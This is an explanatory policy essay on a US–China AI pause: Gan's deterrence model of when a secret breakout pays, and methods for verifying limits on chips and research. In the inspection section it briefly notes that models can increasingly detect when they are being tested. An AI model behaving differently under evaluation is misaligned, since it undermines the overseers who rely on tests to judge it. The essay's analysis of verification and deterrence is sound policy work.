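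Even if the threat of sabotage slowed both countries, it would leave more time for mistakes. Sarah Kreps, who contributed to the same volume as Fearon and Mueller, thinks the main danger is a long period when states are unsure of each other's capabilities. If the chance of an attack on a false alarm were 1% a month, the chance of at least one such attack over five years would be about 45%. Miles Brundage, also in that volume, sees speed as the greater danger because it encourages developers to neglect safety.

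The threat of sabotage can slow a programme without driving it underground only if stopping makes the programme safer from attack. Mueller lists reassurance alongside defence and retaliation as a way to prevent attacks, and Mazarr proposes that both governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. An unconditional promise would end MAIM, but a government could limit its promise to programmes that are open to inspection. In the calculation above, a state that holds back faces a 40% chance of attack. If inspections cut that chance to 10%, holding back becomes the better choice again.

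## How long can a pause last before a secret advance pays?

The time a country has to answer a breakout depends on how quickly its rival could catch up. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates this for a leader that pauses alone and for two countries that pause together.

### When the leader pauses alone

In Gan's model, a follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap. If the leader stops when the gap is G, the follower catches up after ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months.

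In a hypothetical example, a follower is 30 points behind the leader on some scale of capability. Its own research adds 1 point a month, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the gap each month, which at first adds another 4 points. If the leader also gains 5 points a month, the lag stays at six months. If the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, twice the original lag, because diffusion adds less as the gap narrows. After six months, the follower is still about 9 points behind and gains only a little over 2 points a month.

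Gan's main scenario uses the same lag and catch-up time, but the follower's research speeds up as its chips and models improve. The scenario draws on the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months and that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

The project uses these figures to argue that the United States could slow down alone for a while. China might then slow down too. If it did not, it would have weaker American models to copy or steal, and the United States could speed up again before losing its lead. But the project thinks a unilateral slowdown would gain a year or so at most, whereas an international agreement could gain years or decades.

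In Gan's scenario, a lone 12-month pause spent on safety research lowers the probability of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. This assumes that the danger from both countries ends when either of them builds AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it also builds such AI, the same pause lowers the probability only from 99% to 94%.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

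A leader that slows down can stay ahead but still lose more than half of its time to respond. If the leader in the example slows from 5 points a month to 2, the follower never overtakes it, because the follower gains less from diffusion as the gap closes and its own research adds only 1 point a month. But the gap shrinks toward 7.5 points, and from there the follower could catch a stopped leader in about five months. In Gan's scenario, the leader can stay ahead by devoting about 0.86% of its compute to capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. If it uses only 0.5%, the follower can overtake it after about 20 months.

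The AI Futures Project has suggested capping the existential risk that each company may cause, for example at 1% a month. This is one of the domestic rules that can backfire when the follower keeps racing. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes such a cap as fixing the risk and letting the delay adjust. The cap that Gan tests lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65% when there is no foreign rival, but raises the global probability from 80% to 97% when a follower is racing. A rule that lets companies automate research only with older models similarly lowers the leader's own risk to 68% but raises the global risk to 87%.

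Both rules slow the leader most when its AI is already very capable, which is when it is most dangerous for a follower to catch up. A rule that reserves compute for customers and safety research works better because it spreads the delay more evenly. If it leaves 5% of compute for capability research and reserves 25% for safety, the global probability falls to 41%.

The AI Futures Project prefers a well-run risk ceiling to fixed shares of compute because it wants most of the delay to come late, when capable AI can help with safety research. Gan's result suggests that this argument suits a joint slowdown better than a unilateral one. The result also assumes that the danger ends when the first country finishes. Without that assumption, the risk is 99% under both racing and the ceiling, and 86% under fixed shares of compute.

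### What a joint pause is worth

If both countries stop, neither falls behind, so they can pause for longer than a lone leader could, though each still has a reason to cheat. Assuming the first to finish ends the danger, a joint pause of 12 months lowers Gan's global probability of catastrophe to 27%, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3%.

Gan gives each country four possible payoffs. Survival is worth 1. Full strategic control, meaning power over what happens after the race, adds 4. The two countries share control equally if both pause or both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 and pausing subtracts 0.2.

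| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both pause | 10% | 90% × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breakout: it advances and the rival does not respond | 20% | 80% × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Race: both advance | 40% | 60% × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: the rival advances and it does not respond | 20% | 80% × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a pause needs a penalty for cheating. In the model, the penalty is that a country that discovers a breakout in time restarts its own development, so both countries race. That country has good reason to restart, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6.

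A pause holds only if monitoring is good enough to deter a breakout. A country that keeps to the pause gets 2.5. If it breaks out, it gets 3.2 if it escapes detection and 1.0 if the rival finds out in time. It therefore stands to gain 0.7 or lose 1.5, so breaking out stops being attractive once the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%.

Both countries also have to accept the monitoring, which they would do only if it reduced each country's payoff by at most 1.5, the difference between cooperating and racing. Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of times a month it would reveal a breakout, and sets the reduction in each country's payoff at 27m. The highest m that either country would accept is therefore 1.5/27, or 0.0556, at which a breakout would go unnoticed for 18 months on average.

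These two conditions determine how much time the countries need. The chance of detecting a breakout within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when mw is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. At the highest level of monitoring the countries would accept, m is 0.0556, so this takes 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window. If a secret programme could catch up any sooner, the burden of enough monitoring to deter it would outweigh each country's gain from the pause.

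### Why time runs out

At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, much longer than the critical window. But both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore closes the same gap faster.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monthly chance of detection needed | Value of pausing after paying for monitoring |
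|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.1% | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.7% | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.4% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.2% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.5% | 0.70 |

The pause holds only while the value in the last column stays above 1.0, the value of racing, and it falls below that after month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter a breakout in month 24, but both countries would prefer racing to pausing with the monitoring required. Their models would not have changed, so an analyst who tracked only the gap between the models would see no warning.

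A fixed deadline for detection also becomes unsafe as the pause goes on. If a breakout began at the start, a country that took ten months to detect it would have two months to spare. If the breakout began in month 12, the follower would already have been ahead for more than a month by the time it was detected.

*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from Tom Davidson's research group Forethought, separately reached a similar conclusion. It criticises Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed US–China deal, for letting chips pile up while software stands still. Under the plan, compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase made an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, as the AI Futures Project estimates, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033. Detecting a violation within days might then be too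 slow. New algorithms would also pile up, because researchers could publish methods that developers were not allowed to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt them at once.

A failed pause may be worse than none. According to *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, it can use up a country's lead and its political support for slowing down, while leaving the world with more chips. Its author still thinks even a simple slowdown is probably better than nothing.

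### What moves the date

Gan changes one condition at a time to see how long the agreement would last:

| Change to the main scenario | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | the pause cannot start |
| Restarting development takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
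| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | the pause cannot start |

Halving the cost of monitoring cuts the critical window to 3.45 months. The limit of 31.8 months arises only because the pause in the scenario ends after 36 months. If the follower started a secret programme after month 31.8, the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up. In a longer pause, the time the follower needs to catch up would keep falling towards the critical window. At month 31.8 it is already down to 4.2 months, close to the critical 3.45.

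The agreement is much more fragile when the two countries are nearly equal. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months through its own research alone. If monitoring cost half as much, a pause between these two countries could at least begin.

If the countries are equal in compute and capability, any secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. A pause is then possible only if a small lead is not decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, the pause holds until month 12.4, but if it takes only six months, the pause cannot start. Plan A could create this problem. Forethought expects it to bring China close to the United States in compute and, by making research public, in algorithms.

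In Gan's simulation, a follower that does as much safety research as the leader lowers the global risk during a 36-month pause by about a third. In the game, the same reduction raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. That makes a breakout less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

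### Why a 32% chance of detection can be enough

In the model, a country keeps to the agreement even though it could break it with a 68% chance of success, because it has much more to lose than to gain. At the start of the pause, a country that broke out would go undetected for about 31 months on average, far longer than the 12 months it needs to catch up. But the expected value of trying is still only 2.5, the same as cooperating.

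This does little to help the other country if the rival breaks out anyway, which it might do if its leaders overestimate their ability to hide or care more about winning than they do in the model. A more cautious government would consider both whether its rival has a reason to attempt a breakout and how likely it is to catch one.

If a country would accept at most a 10% chance that a breakout succeeds, it needs six times as much monitoring as deterrence requires. At Gan's prices, that would cost each country 5.2, but the pause is worth only 1.5. Even enough monitoring for a 50% chance of catching the breakout would cost slightly more than the pause is worth. An agreement with these payoffs therefore has to rely on the rival's self-interest, because neither country would pay for the monitoring it would need to be safe otherwise.

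### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan chose the values of survival and control as an illustration, without evidence for them, and the result depends heavily on both. If control is worth 6 instead of 4 and everything else stays the same, the critical window grows to 8.6 months and the pause fails at about month 12. A government that believes superintelligence will settle everything would value control even more highly, so the governments most worried about losing the race would also find a pause hardest to sustain.

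The risks in the payoff table are also much lower than those in Gan's own simulation, where a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe instead of 40%. With the simulated risks, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather wait than join the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the leader's threat to join it to be believable, but the pause then holds only until month 10.4. In a version where full-speed development carries only a 25% risk, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause is worth so little that it fails almost immediately.

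Forethought has a similar doubt about Plan A, which relies on a harsher response than restarting. If one country broke the deal, the other could destroy its data centres. A government that retaliated this way would expect to lose its own data centres, factories and much of its economy, so it might prefer to race.

Several of the model's main physical inputs come from a single post of tentative proposals, which took the AI Futures Project "the better part of a week". But the length of the takeoff has little effect on how long the pause holds. When Gan doubles the full-speed development time from 18 months to 36, the pause holds until month 19.1.

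Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom he cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country. If inspections exposed secrets worth 0.5 to each country, regardless of the number of inspections, each country would spend at most 1.0 on monitoring. The critical window would rise to 10.3 months, and the pause would fail before month 6. The model also leaves out false alarms, which could restart the race when nobody had cheated.

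By the model's definition, a breakout is decisive once the follower passes the paused leader, but in Gan's simulation the leader still finishes first. Even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader restarts with far more research capacity and finishes in month 39.6. A breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, perhaps to coerce the leader or attack its programme. If all that matters is who finishes first, the follower has little reason to cheat, and the pause is more stable than Gan's date suggests.

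The follower also has to worry that the leader will break out. Gan assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to respond. If that time shrinks as the leader's compute grows, the pause could fail at month 12.4. Gan also treats each review of the agreement separately, but a government has more to lose by cheating if it expects to renew the pause many times, and may cheat early if it expects the pause to collapse soon.

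The figure of 18.9 months is therefore not a forecast. Gan's finding that a pause becomes harder to maintain as chips accumulate is more dependable, because it follows from the growth of compute and holds in all of his variations in which the countries have any time to respond.

### If the estimate of the rival is wrong

Misjudging the rival can make deterrence fail without either government noticing. Suppose American officials believe that China would need 12 months to catch up, and pay for just enough monitoring to deter a breakout. If China really needs seven months, the chance of detecting the breakout in time is 20%, not the 32% they expected. Breaking out is then worth 2.76 to China on average, more than the 2.5 it gets from cooperating. Chinese officials may notice this, though, because they can judge their own programme better than outsiders can.

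Diffusion is the hardest quantity to estimate. Gan compares followers that look identical from outside because all are six months behind and advancing at the same speed when the pause begins. The pause lasts 18.9 months if 81% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, 8 months if 61% does, and 2.5 months if 41% does.

Chip counts suggest that Gan's main scenario may underestimate China. It has China doing its own research at the speed expected from 1.7% of America's compute, but public estimates put China's share at a tenth to a fifth of America's, most likely about a seventh. In Gan's model, a seventh of the compute would let China do research at about 38% of the American pace, nearly three times the speed he assumes. If China was also keeping pace with America at a six-month lag, the pause would fail between month 2.5 and month 8. The 1.7% figure could still be right if Chinese developers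 put a much smaller share of their chips into research or divide them among many competing programmes.

The effects of lag and compute are easier to see if diffusion stops completely when the pause begins. Gan's formula for that case gives the following dates, assuming that both countries would put the same share of their compute into research:

| Follower's compute compared with the leader's | Four-month lag | Six-month lag | Eight-month lag |
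|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | month 5 | month 11 | month 15 |
| One seventh | month 2 | month 8 | month 12 |
| One fifth | cannot start | month 5 | month 9 |

Misjudging the lag by two months moves the estimated date by about four to six months, and mistaking a fifth of the leader's compute for a tenth moves it by about six. A two-month error in the lag would be easy to make, because analysts do not know how long developers keep new models to themselves.

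### Ways to lengthen the window

The leader can gain time by slowing the follower. In Gan's scenario, halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. The Institute for Progress recommends measures of both kinds to the US government, including tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and better protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Gan leaves out the drawbacks of such measures. For example, China may see them as preparation for a race and trust the United States less, just as the two countries are trying to agree on a pause.

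Protecting models from theft could also let the leader slow down without shrinking its lead. American companies cannot yet stop a determined foreign government from stealing their models, so if they race ahead, China may get their best models soon after they do. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down while rushing to improve security might leave the United States with a larger lead than racing would once AI surpasses people.

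A more direct remedy is to stop adding chips, because growth in their number shortens the follower's catch-up time. Forethought suggests banning new chip factories and data centres at first while letting software improve slowly. But software advances leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does. They may also lead to AI systems whose reasoning people cannot read, whereas more chips would let developers run larger versions of systems they understand better. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer. It would start by limiting chips because governments could lift the limit later but would be very reluctant to destroy chips already built.

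Governments could also agree to a shorter pause. In Gan's main scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day needs 12 months to catch up, so a leader that restarts after 11 months is still ahead even if it never detects the cheating. The leader loses that protection if the two countries extend the pause without checking for cheating, because a secret programme may already be 11 months old.

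In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends a pause with a fixed term, during which a new international body would work out the conditions for resuming development safely. A country could leave early in extraordinary circumstances if it gave four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, to give members time to respond if a country outside the agreement starts building one. But a fixed term lets companies prepare to race as soon as the pause ends, and a notice period gives no warning if a country cheats without leaving.

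Preparing to restart quickly would help against a country that cheats, since each month of delay in restarting shortens Gan's pause by about four months. But it would also make a breakout easier, because a country that keeps its researchers and data centres ready to resume work within days could use them for a secret programme.

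## What could inspectors verify, and what could they miss?

A pause would leave researchers and data centres in place, so each country would want to inspect the other. Inspectors would have to check that declared chips do only what their owners report, look for undeclared chips, and find out whether anyone is doing forbidden research.

Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that checking declared sites is not enough. Until 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked that countries still had the nuclear material they had declared, and Iraq passed these checks. After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site the agency had been visiting. In 1997 the agency's board approved an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to undeclared sites in countries that accept it.

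AI inspectors would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors in one respect, because discovering a better AI algorithm may take only a few computers, while making fuel for a bomb takes a large plant.

### Research needs fewer chips than training

A software intelligence explosion would come from better algorithms, so a country could respect every limit on large training runs and still move toward one. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

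Eight chips would not be enough for an intelligence explosion. A developer needs far more to test ideas at scale, train a frontier model with a new algorithm or run a large automated workforce.

Inspectors could make secret research harder to use even if they could not find it. Scher recommends that they review the code for training runs on monitored clusters, looking for methods that nobody knew before the agreement. This would keep secret discoveries out of the largest data centres, but a country could still use them in undeclared data centres, which is why Scher considers those the most difficult problem.

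### Checking declared chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, describes six layers of verification, three that monitor chips and three that rely on people. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, but they consider only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, not small experiments.

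Security features built into a chip could record what it runs, and software could compare the record with what the owner declared. This could be the most precise method, but both countries would have to trust the company that designed the chip. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in the H20, so Beijing might not trust Nvidia.

Inspectors could instead attach devices to existing chips. Network taps would copy the data that chips exchange, so that inspectors could check whether it fits the declared work. Sensors would measure electricity use and other physical signs of how much work the chips had done. Inspectors would repeat a sample of the declared jobs on a computer that both countries trusted, and check that the declared jobs added up to the total work measured.

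*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre's owner has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. This requires great precision at a large site. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s and the agreement bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations. At half its peak 8-bit speed, an H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, so about 280,000 chip-hours would reach the limit. The data centre provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could not account for 0.4% of them, they could not rule out a forbidden run.

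Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. Plants that process uranium or plutonium regularly report small amounts of "material unaccounted for" because their measurements are imprecise. Inspectors have to decide whether a discrepancy is an error or a theft, and AI inspectors would need agreed rules for the same decision.

A simpler approach would limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train one model across many groups. Inspectors would not have to see any code, but the limit would do little to stop research, because small experiments fit within one group and automated researchers can exchange ideas as text.

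Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the methods they examine still need years of development. Physical access can often replace them, since inspectors could count chips and install cameras right away. A secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and saves copies of its memory could be ready to add to existing chips in less than two years. It would be in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it.

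In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US government to speed up work on verification, although they are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm. If governments want an agreement later, they cannot quickly make up for years of engineering work that was not done.

### Relying on people to reveal a secret project

A country is unlikely to let inspectors put sensors in a data centre whose existence it denies. Baker and colleagues' other layers (whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence) could help find such a site, and all three are possible with today's technology.

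Scher suggests paying whistleblowers and offering asylum to them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the money it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. How well this would work against a secret AI project depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. If each member of a 100-person project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 63%, compared with 10% for a ten-person project. If AI did most of the research, a project would need fewer people, so whistleblowing would become less effective as an intelligence explosion approached.

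Interviews could wrongly flag many more people than they catch. Scher and colleagues have estimated that tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research. Suppose inspectors interview 20,000 of them, including 50 who work on a secret project and lie about it. If a lie detector catches 60% of liars and wrongly flags 5% of honest people, it would flag 30 members of the project and almost 1,000 innocent researchers. Real polygraphs may be less accurate, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. The results could help investigators decide where to look next, but would be poor grounds for accusing a country of cheating.

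Intelligence agencies can operate without the other country's permission, but they may not convince other governments if they can't show their evidence without exposing its source. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 let each side monitor the other by its own means and banned interference with that monitoring. An AI agreement could include the same rule, though Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes.

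Inspectors could also demand to visit a suspicious site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request such a visit to another member's site, and the inspected country cannot refuse, but no member has ever made a request. A government may fear that an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass it or lead to retaliation. An AI agreement could make short-notice visits routine, so that requesting one would not amount to an accusation.

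Several weak detection methods can deter cheating if they work independently. Gan's pause needed a 32% chance of timely detection at the start. Three independent methods, each with a 12% chance, could provide that. But whistleblowers, interviews and human sources all depend on insiders who are willing to talk. If a project's staff stay loyal, all three are likely to fail together.

### Inspecting research

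Scher lists 28 ways to check or enforce limits on research. Eight are for finding covert projects, twelve for monitoring declared organisations and five for checking the use of declared chips. The remaining three would prevent the development or spread of AI systems, algorithms and data that could speed up research.

For declared organisations, Scher favours automated checks. An AI system could read a company's code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations, so foreign inspectors would not see the rest. Similar tools could check what people ask AI systems to do and what the systems produce. Companies already use such tools to find programming errors and prevent misuse. It would be much harder to prove to a foreign government that the tools checked all the relevant work, and that nobody had fooled or tampered with the AI doing the checking.

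Human inspectors could also work inside the companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Companies could register their research plans in advance, which would prevent accidental violations and make deliberate ones harder to excuse. Inspectors could test new models for improvements that the permitted research does not explain. Finding one would justify an investigation but not prove cheating, because nobody can predict a model's abilities precisely and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

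All these checks require a definition of forbidden research, which Scher does not provide. A limit on the size of training runs is fairly easy to define. Research that makes AI more capable is harder to separate from permitted safety research, because both can use the same methods.

A legal ban might discourage most researchers even without inspections. Scher guesses that it would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. The guess applies least to a secret government project, since the government would protect its staff from prosecution.

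| Method | What it helps detect | Readiness | What the inspected country reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site chip counts and cameras | Removal of declared chips | Available now | Location and size of its data centres |
| Security features in chips | Misuse of declared chips | Needs further research and perhaps new chips | Little if the features are secure, but possibly a great deal if they contain a back door |
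| Network taps | Misuse of declared chips | One version possible in under two years | Data passing between chips, unless the analysis is confidential |
| Power sensors and repeated jobs | Unreported work on declared chips | Unsolved technical problems | Code and data for the sampled jobs |
| Automated review of code and AI use | Forbidden research at declared organisations | Similar commercial tools exist, but nobody can yet prove full coverage | Suspected violations, and more if the system is insecure |
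| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Available now | Whatever the staff know |
| National intelligence | Secret projects and false declarations | Available now | Whatever the other country's agencies can find |

### A treaty to stop at today's level

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines many of these methods in a draft treaty for an international halt. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours such a halt. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council and try to bring in every other country. The halt could last for decades, until its members could develop superintelligence safely.

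The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low by present standards, since DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train R1. People could keep using existing models. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, together outside a monitored site.

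The draft also bans research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Without that ban, the limits on chips would soon lose their value. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. After two years at that rate, the same 16 chips could reach the original level of capability in about 11 weeks. A single breakthrough can reduce the computing power needed even faster. The transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, is estimated to have cut it by a factor of 7.2.

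The draft would allow a cluster of eight chips even if it banned the research done on them. Enforcement would therefore depend heavily on watching researchers. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before AI can do much of the researchers' work, because a system that automates research could be dangerous without further training. Once such a system existed, inspectors would have to monitor how people use existing models, which is more invasive. Recent automation at Anthropic and OpenAI makes it less likely that an agreement could start early enough to avoid that monitoring.

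Scher and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Their treaty would give up the American lead, and inspections could leak secrets. It would also leave most AI chips in place, so a country that openly broke the agreement might build superintelligence before others could stop it. If governments had dismantled the chips and chip factories, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so people could still benefit from existing AI.

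### Plan A

In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present the AI Futures Project's Plan A as a scenario. They recommend the plan but do not predict it will happen. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

AI would keep improving for part of that time. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that both countries would raise a shared limit on capability at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would pause with AI at about the level of the most gifted people, and use it to work on alignment. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also proposes making all AI research public.

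Plan A relies on controlling chips. The two governments would jointly control new production, trace existing chips through customer records, and move them to data centres that each could audit. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project expects the governments to find 98.5% of existing chips, and the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of their podcast on the plan, put the cost of the initial hardware at less than $10 billion. Monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

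The plan accounts for the possibility that China hides the remaining 1.5% of chips and uses them to build the most dangerous military AI it can. Alexander reports that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that a capable Chinese effort starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out the plan competently. The scenario has a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents in a world that has about 200 million at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research. It also assumes that the deal begins about a year before AI can fully automate coding, and that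 both countries hold back new algorithms, which could leak to a secret project.

The share of chips that are smuggled depends on the size of the world's chip stock. Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips was about 3% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, twice the undetected share expected under Plan A. The same number would be 0.3% of a stock of 200 million. The smuggled share is not directly comparable with the undetected share, because investigators could locate many of the smuggled chips.

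Scher and colleagues object that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total. Half a million H100-equivalents would be about a quarter of China's stock at the end of 2025. A project of that size would be tiny compared with the legal AI industry of 2029 but could still do a great deal of research. If better algorithms meant that superintelligence needed much less compute, the size of the legal industry would offer little protection.

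### Why the decade does not contradict Gan's clock

In Gan's main scenario, a pause fails after about 19 months, while Alexander reports that a secret project would need more than a decade. The two figures are for different projects. Gan considers a whole national programme that secretly resumes work and only has to overtake a paused rival. Alexander's figure is for a project that uses only the small share of the programme's chips that Plan A's inspectors would not be watching, and that has to reach an intelligence explosion.

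Gan assumes that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast, which gives a rough idea of how much the number of chips matters. The last column below assumes that the project gets no help from outside research.

| Project's share of full-speed research compute | Research speed | Time to make one year of full-speed progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 32 years |
| 0.5%, as in Plan A's scenario | 7% | 14 years |
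| 1.5% | 12% | 8 years |
| One seventh, about China's present share relative to the United States | 38% | 2.6 years |

If superintelligence was a year of full-speed research away when the deal began, the project in Plan A's scenario would need about 14 years. This fits the claim of more than a decade, but small changes in the assumptions can bring the estimate below ten years. A project that had 1.5% of the compute and got half its progress from published research would need about four years. If the agreement began later in an intelligence explosion, less work would remain and the project would need even less time.

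The decade also gives no protection against a country that expels the inspectors and openly takes back its data centres. It would then have all its chips, including those added during the deal, the danger Forethought compares to dry tinder.

### Criticism of Plan A

Some readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that Plan A does too little to stop someone from finding a much more efficient learning algorithm. If researchers published one, a small group with modest hardware might be able to build superintelligence. These readers want to restrict the spread of AI knowledge, whereas the plan would make it public.

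Kokotajlo replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. He is open to a stricter plan if governments come to support one and can reduce the harm. Another reader argued that large training runs would still matter because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. In the study that Scher cites, half of the innovations needed very few chips. Both claims can be true, since a few improvements that need many chips could account for most of the progress. But the next major discovery might not follow the same pattern.

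If American and Chinese officials were present in each other's laboratories, as one critic proposed, both governments would learn about any powerful algorithm developed there, and either could run it in secret. Such an agreement would last only if each government feared the AI too much to use it, even undetected. Publishing the algorithm would extend this problem to every other country with enough chips.

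The plan also needs technology that does not exist yet. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* prioritizes lie detectors and ways to audit AI without exposing private information. The AI Futures Project expects such tools to make both countries very confident by 2040 that no secret project exists. Lie detection is a weak basis for that confidence unless it becomes much more reliable.

Semafor's *View* objects that the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which world leaders set aside self-interest. The monitoring would reduce the need for trust, but the governments would first have to agree to it.

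### When proof of compliance helps an enemy

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough for a rival to detect cheating, but not so much that the rival gains a military advantage. Sometimes no level of monitoring does both. They find evidence of this problem in the Cold War, in the great powers' arms races between the world wars, and in Iraq after 1991.

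In Iraq, inspections brought military and political risks. The United States and Britain bombed the country in December 1998. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Saddam Hussein also did not want Iran to know how weak he was. Iraq had by then destroyed its banned weapons, but its resistance to inspectors convinced many foreign officials that it was still hiding some.

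An AI developer has even more to lose from theft than a nuclear state does. A nuclear inspector may learn how a warhead works but cannot leave with one, whereas an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model itself. The rival could run it at once and use it to speed up its own research. Knowledge of an algorithm could also help the rival, both during the pause and after the agreement ended.

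Technical methods can reduce what inspections expose. Inspectors could rerun jobs on an offline computer guarded by both countries, or use review software that reports only violations. Chips that report their location could give only a general area. But these devices could also be used for spying, so both countries would have to examine them before installing them. The governments would need to trust these protections before the first inspection, because they could not recover a stolen model.

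These methods do much less to protect data centres from attack. A complete inventory of a country's chips would help inspectors, but it would also give the rival a list of targets. This adds little risk for huge sites that satellites can already see, but more for smaller ones. A country that accepted a full inventory would have to give up much of the concealment and dispersal that Mazarr recommends as protection against sabotage.

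Plan A's threat to destroy a cheating country's data centres, which the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", relies on this exposure. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that the chips would eventually contain software that lets either government stop them. A remote shutdown would do less damage than an attack, so the threat to use it is easier to believe. But a government that mistook an accounting error for cheating could shut down much of its rival's AI industry, including systems that businesses and hospitals depend on.

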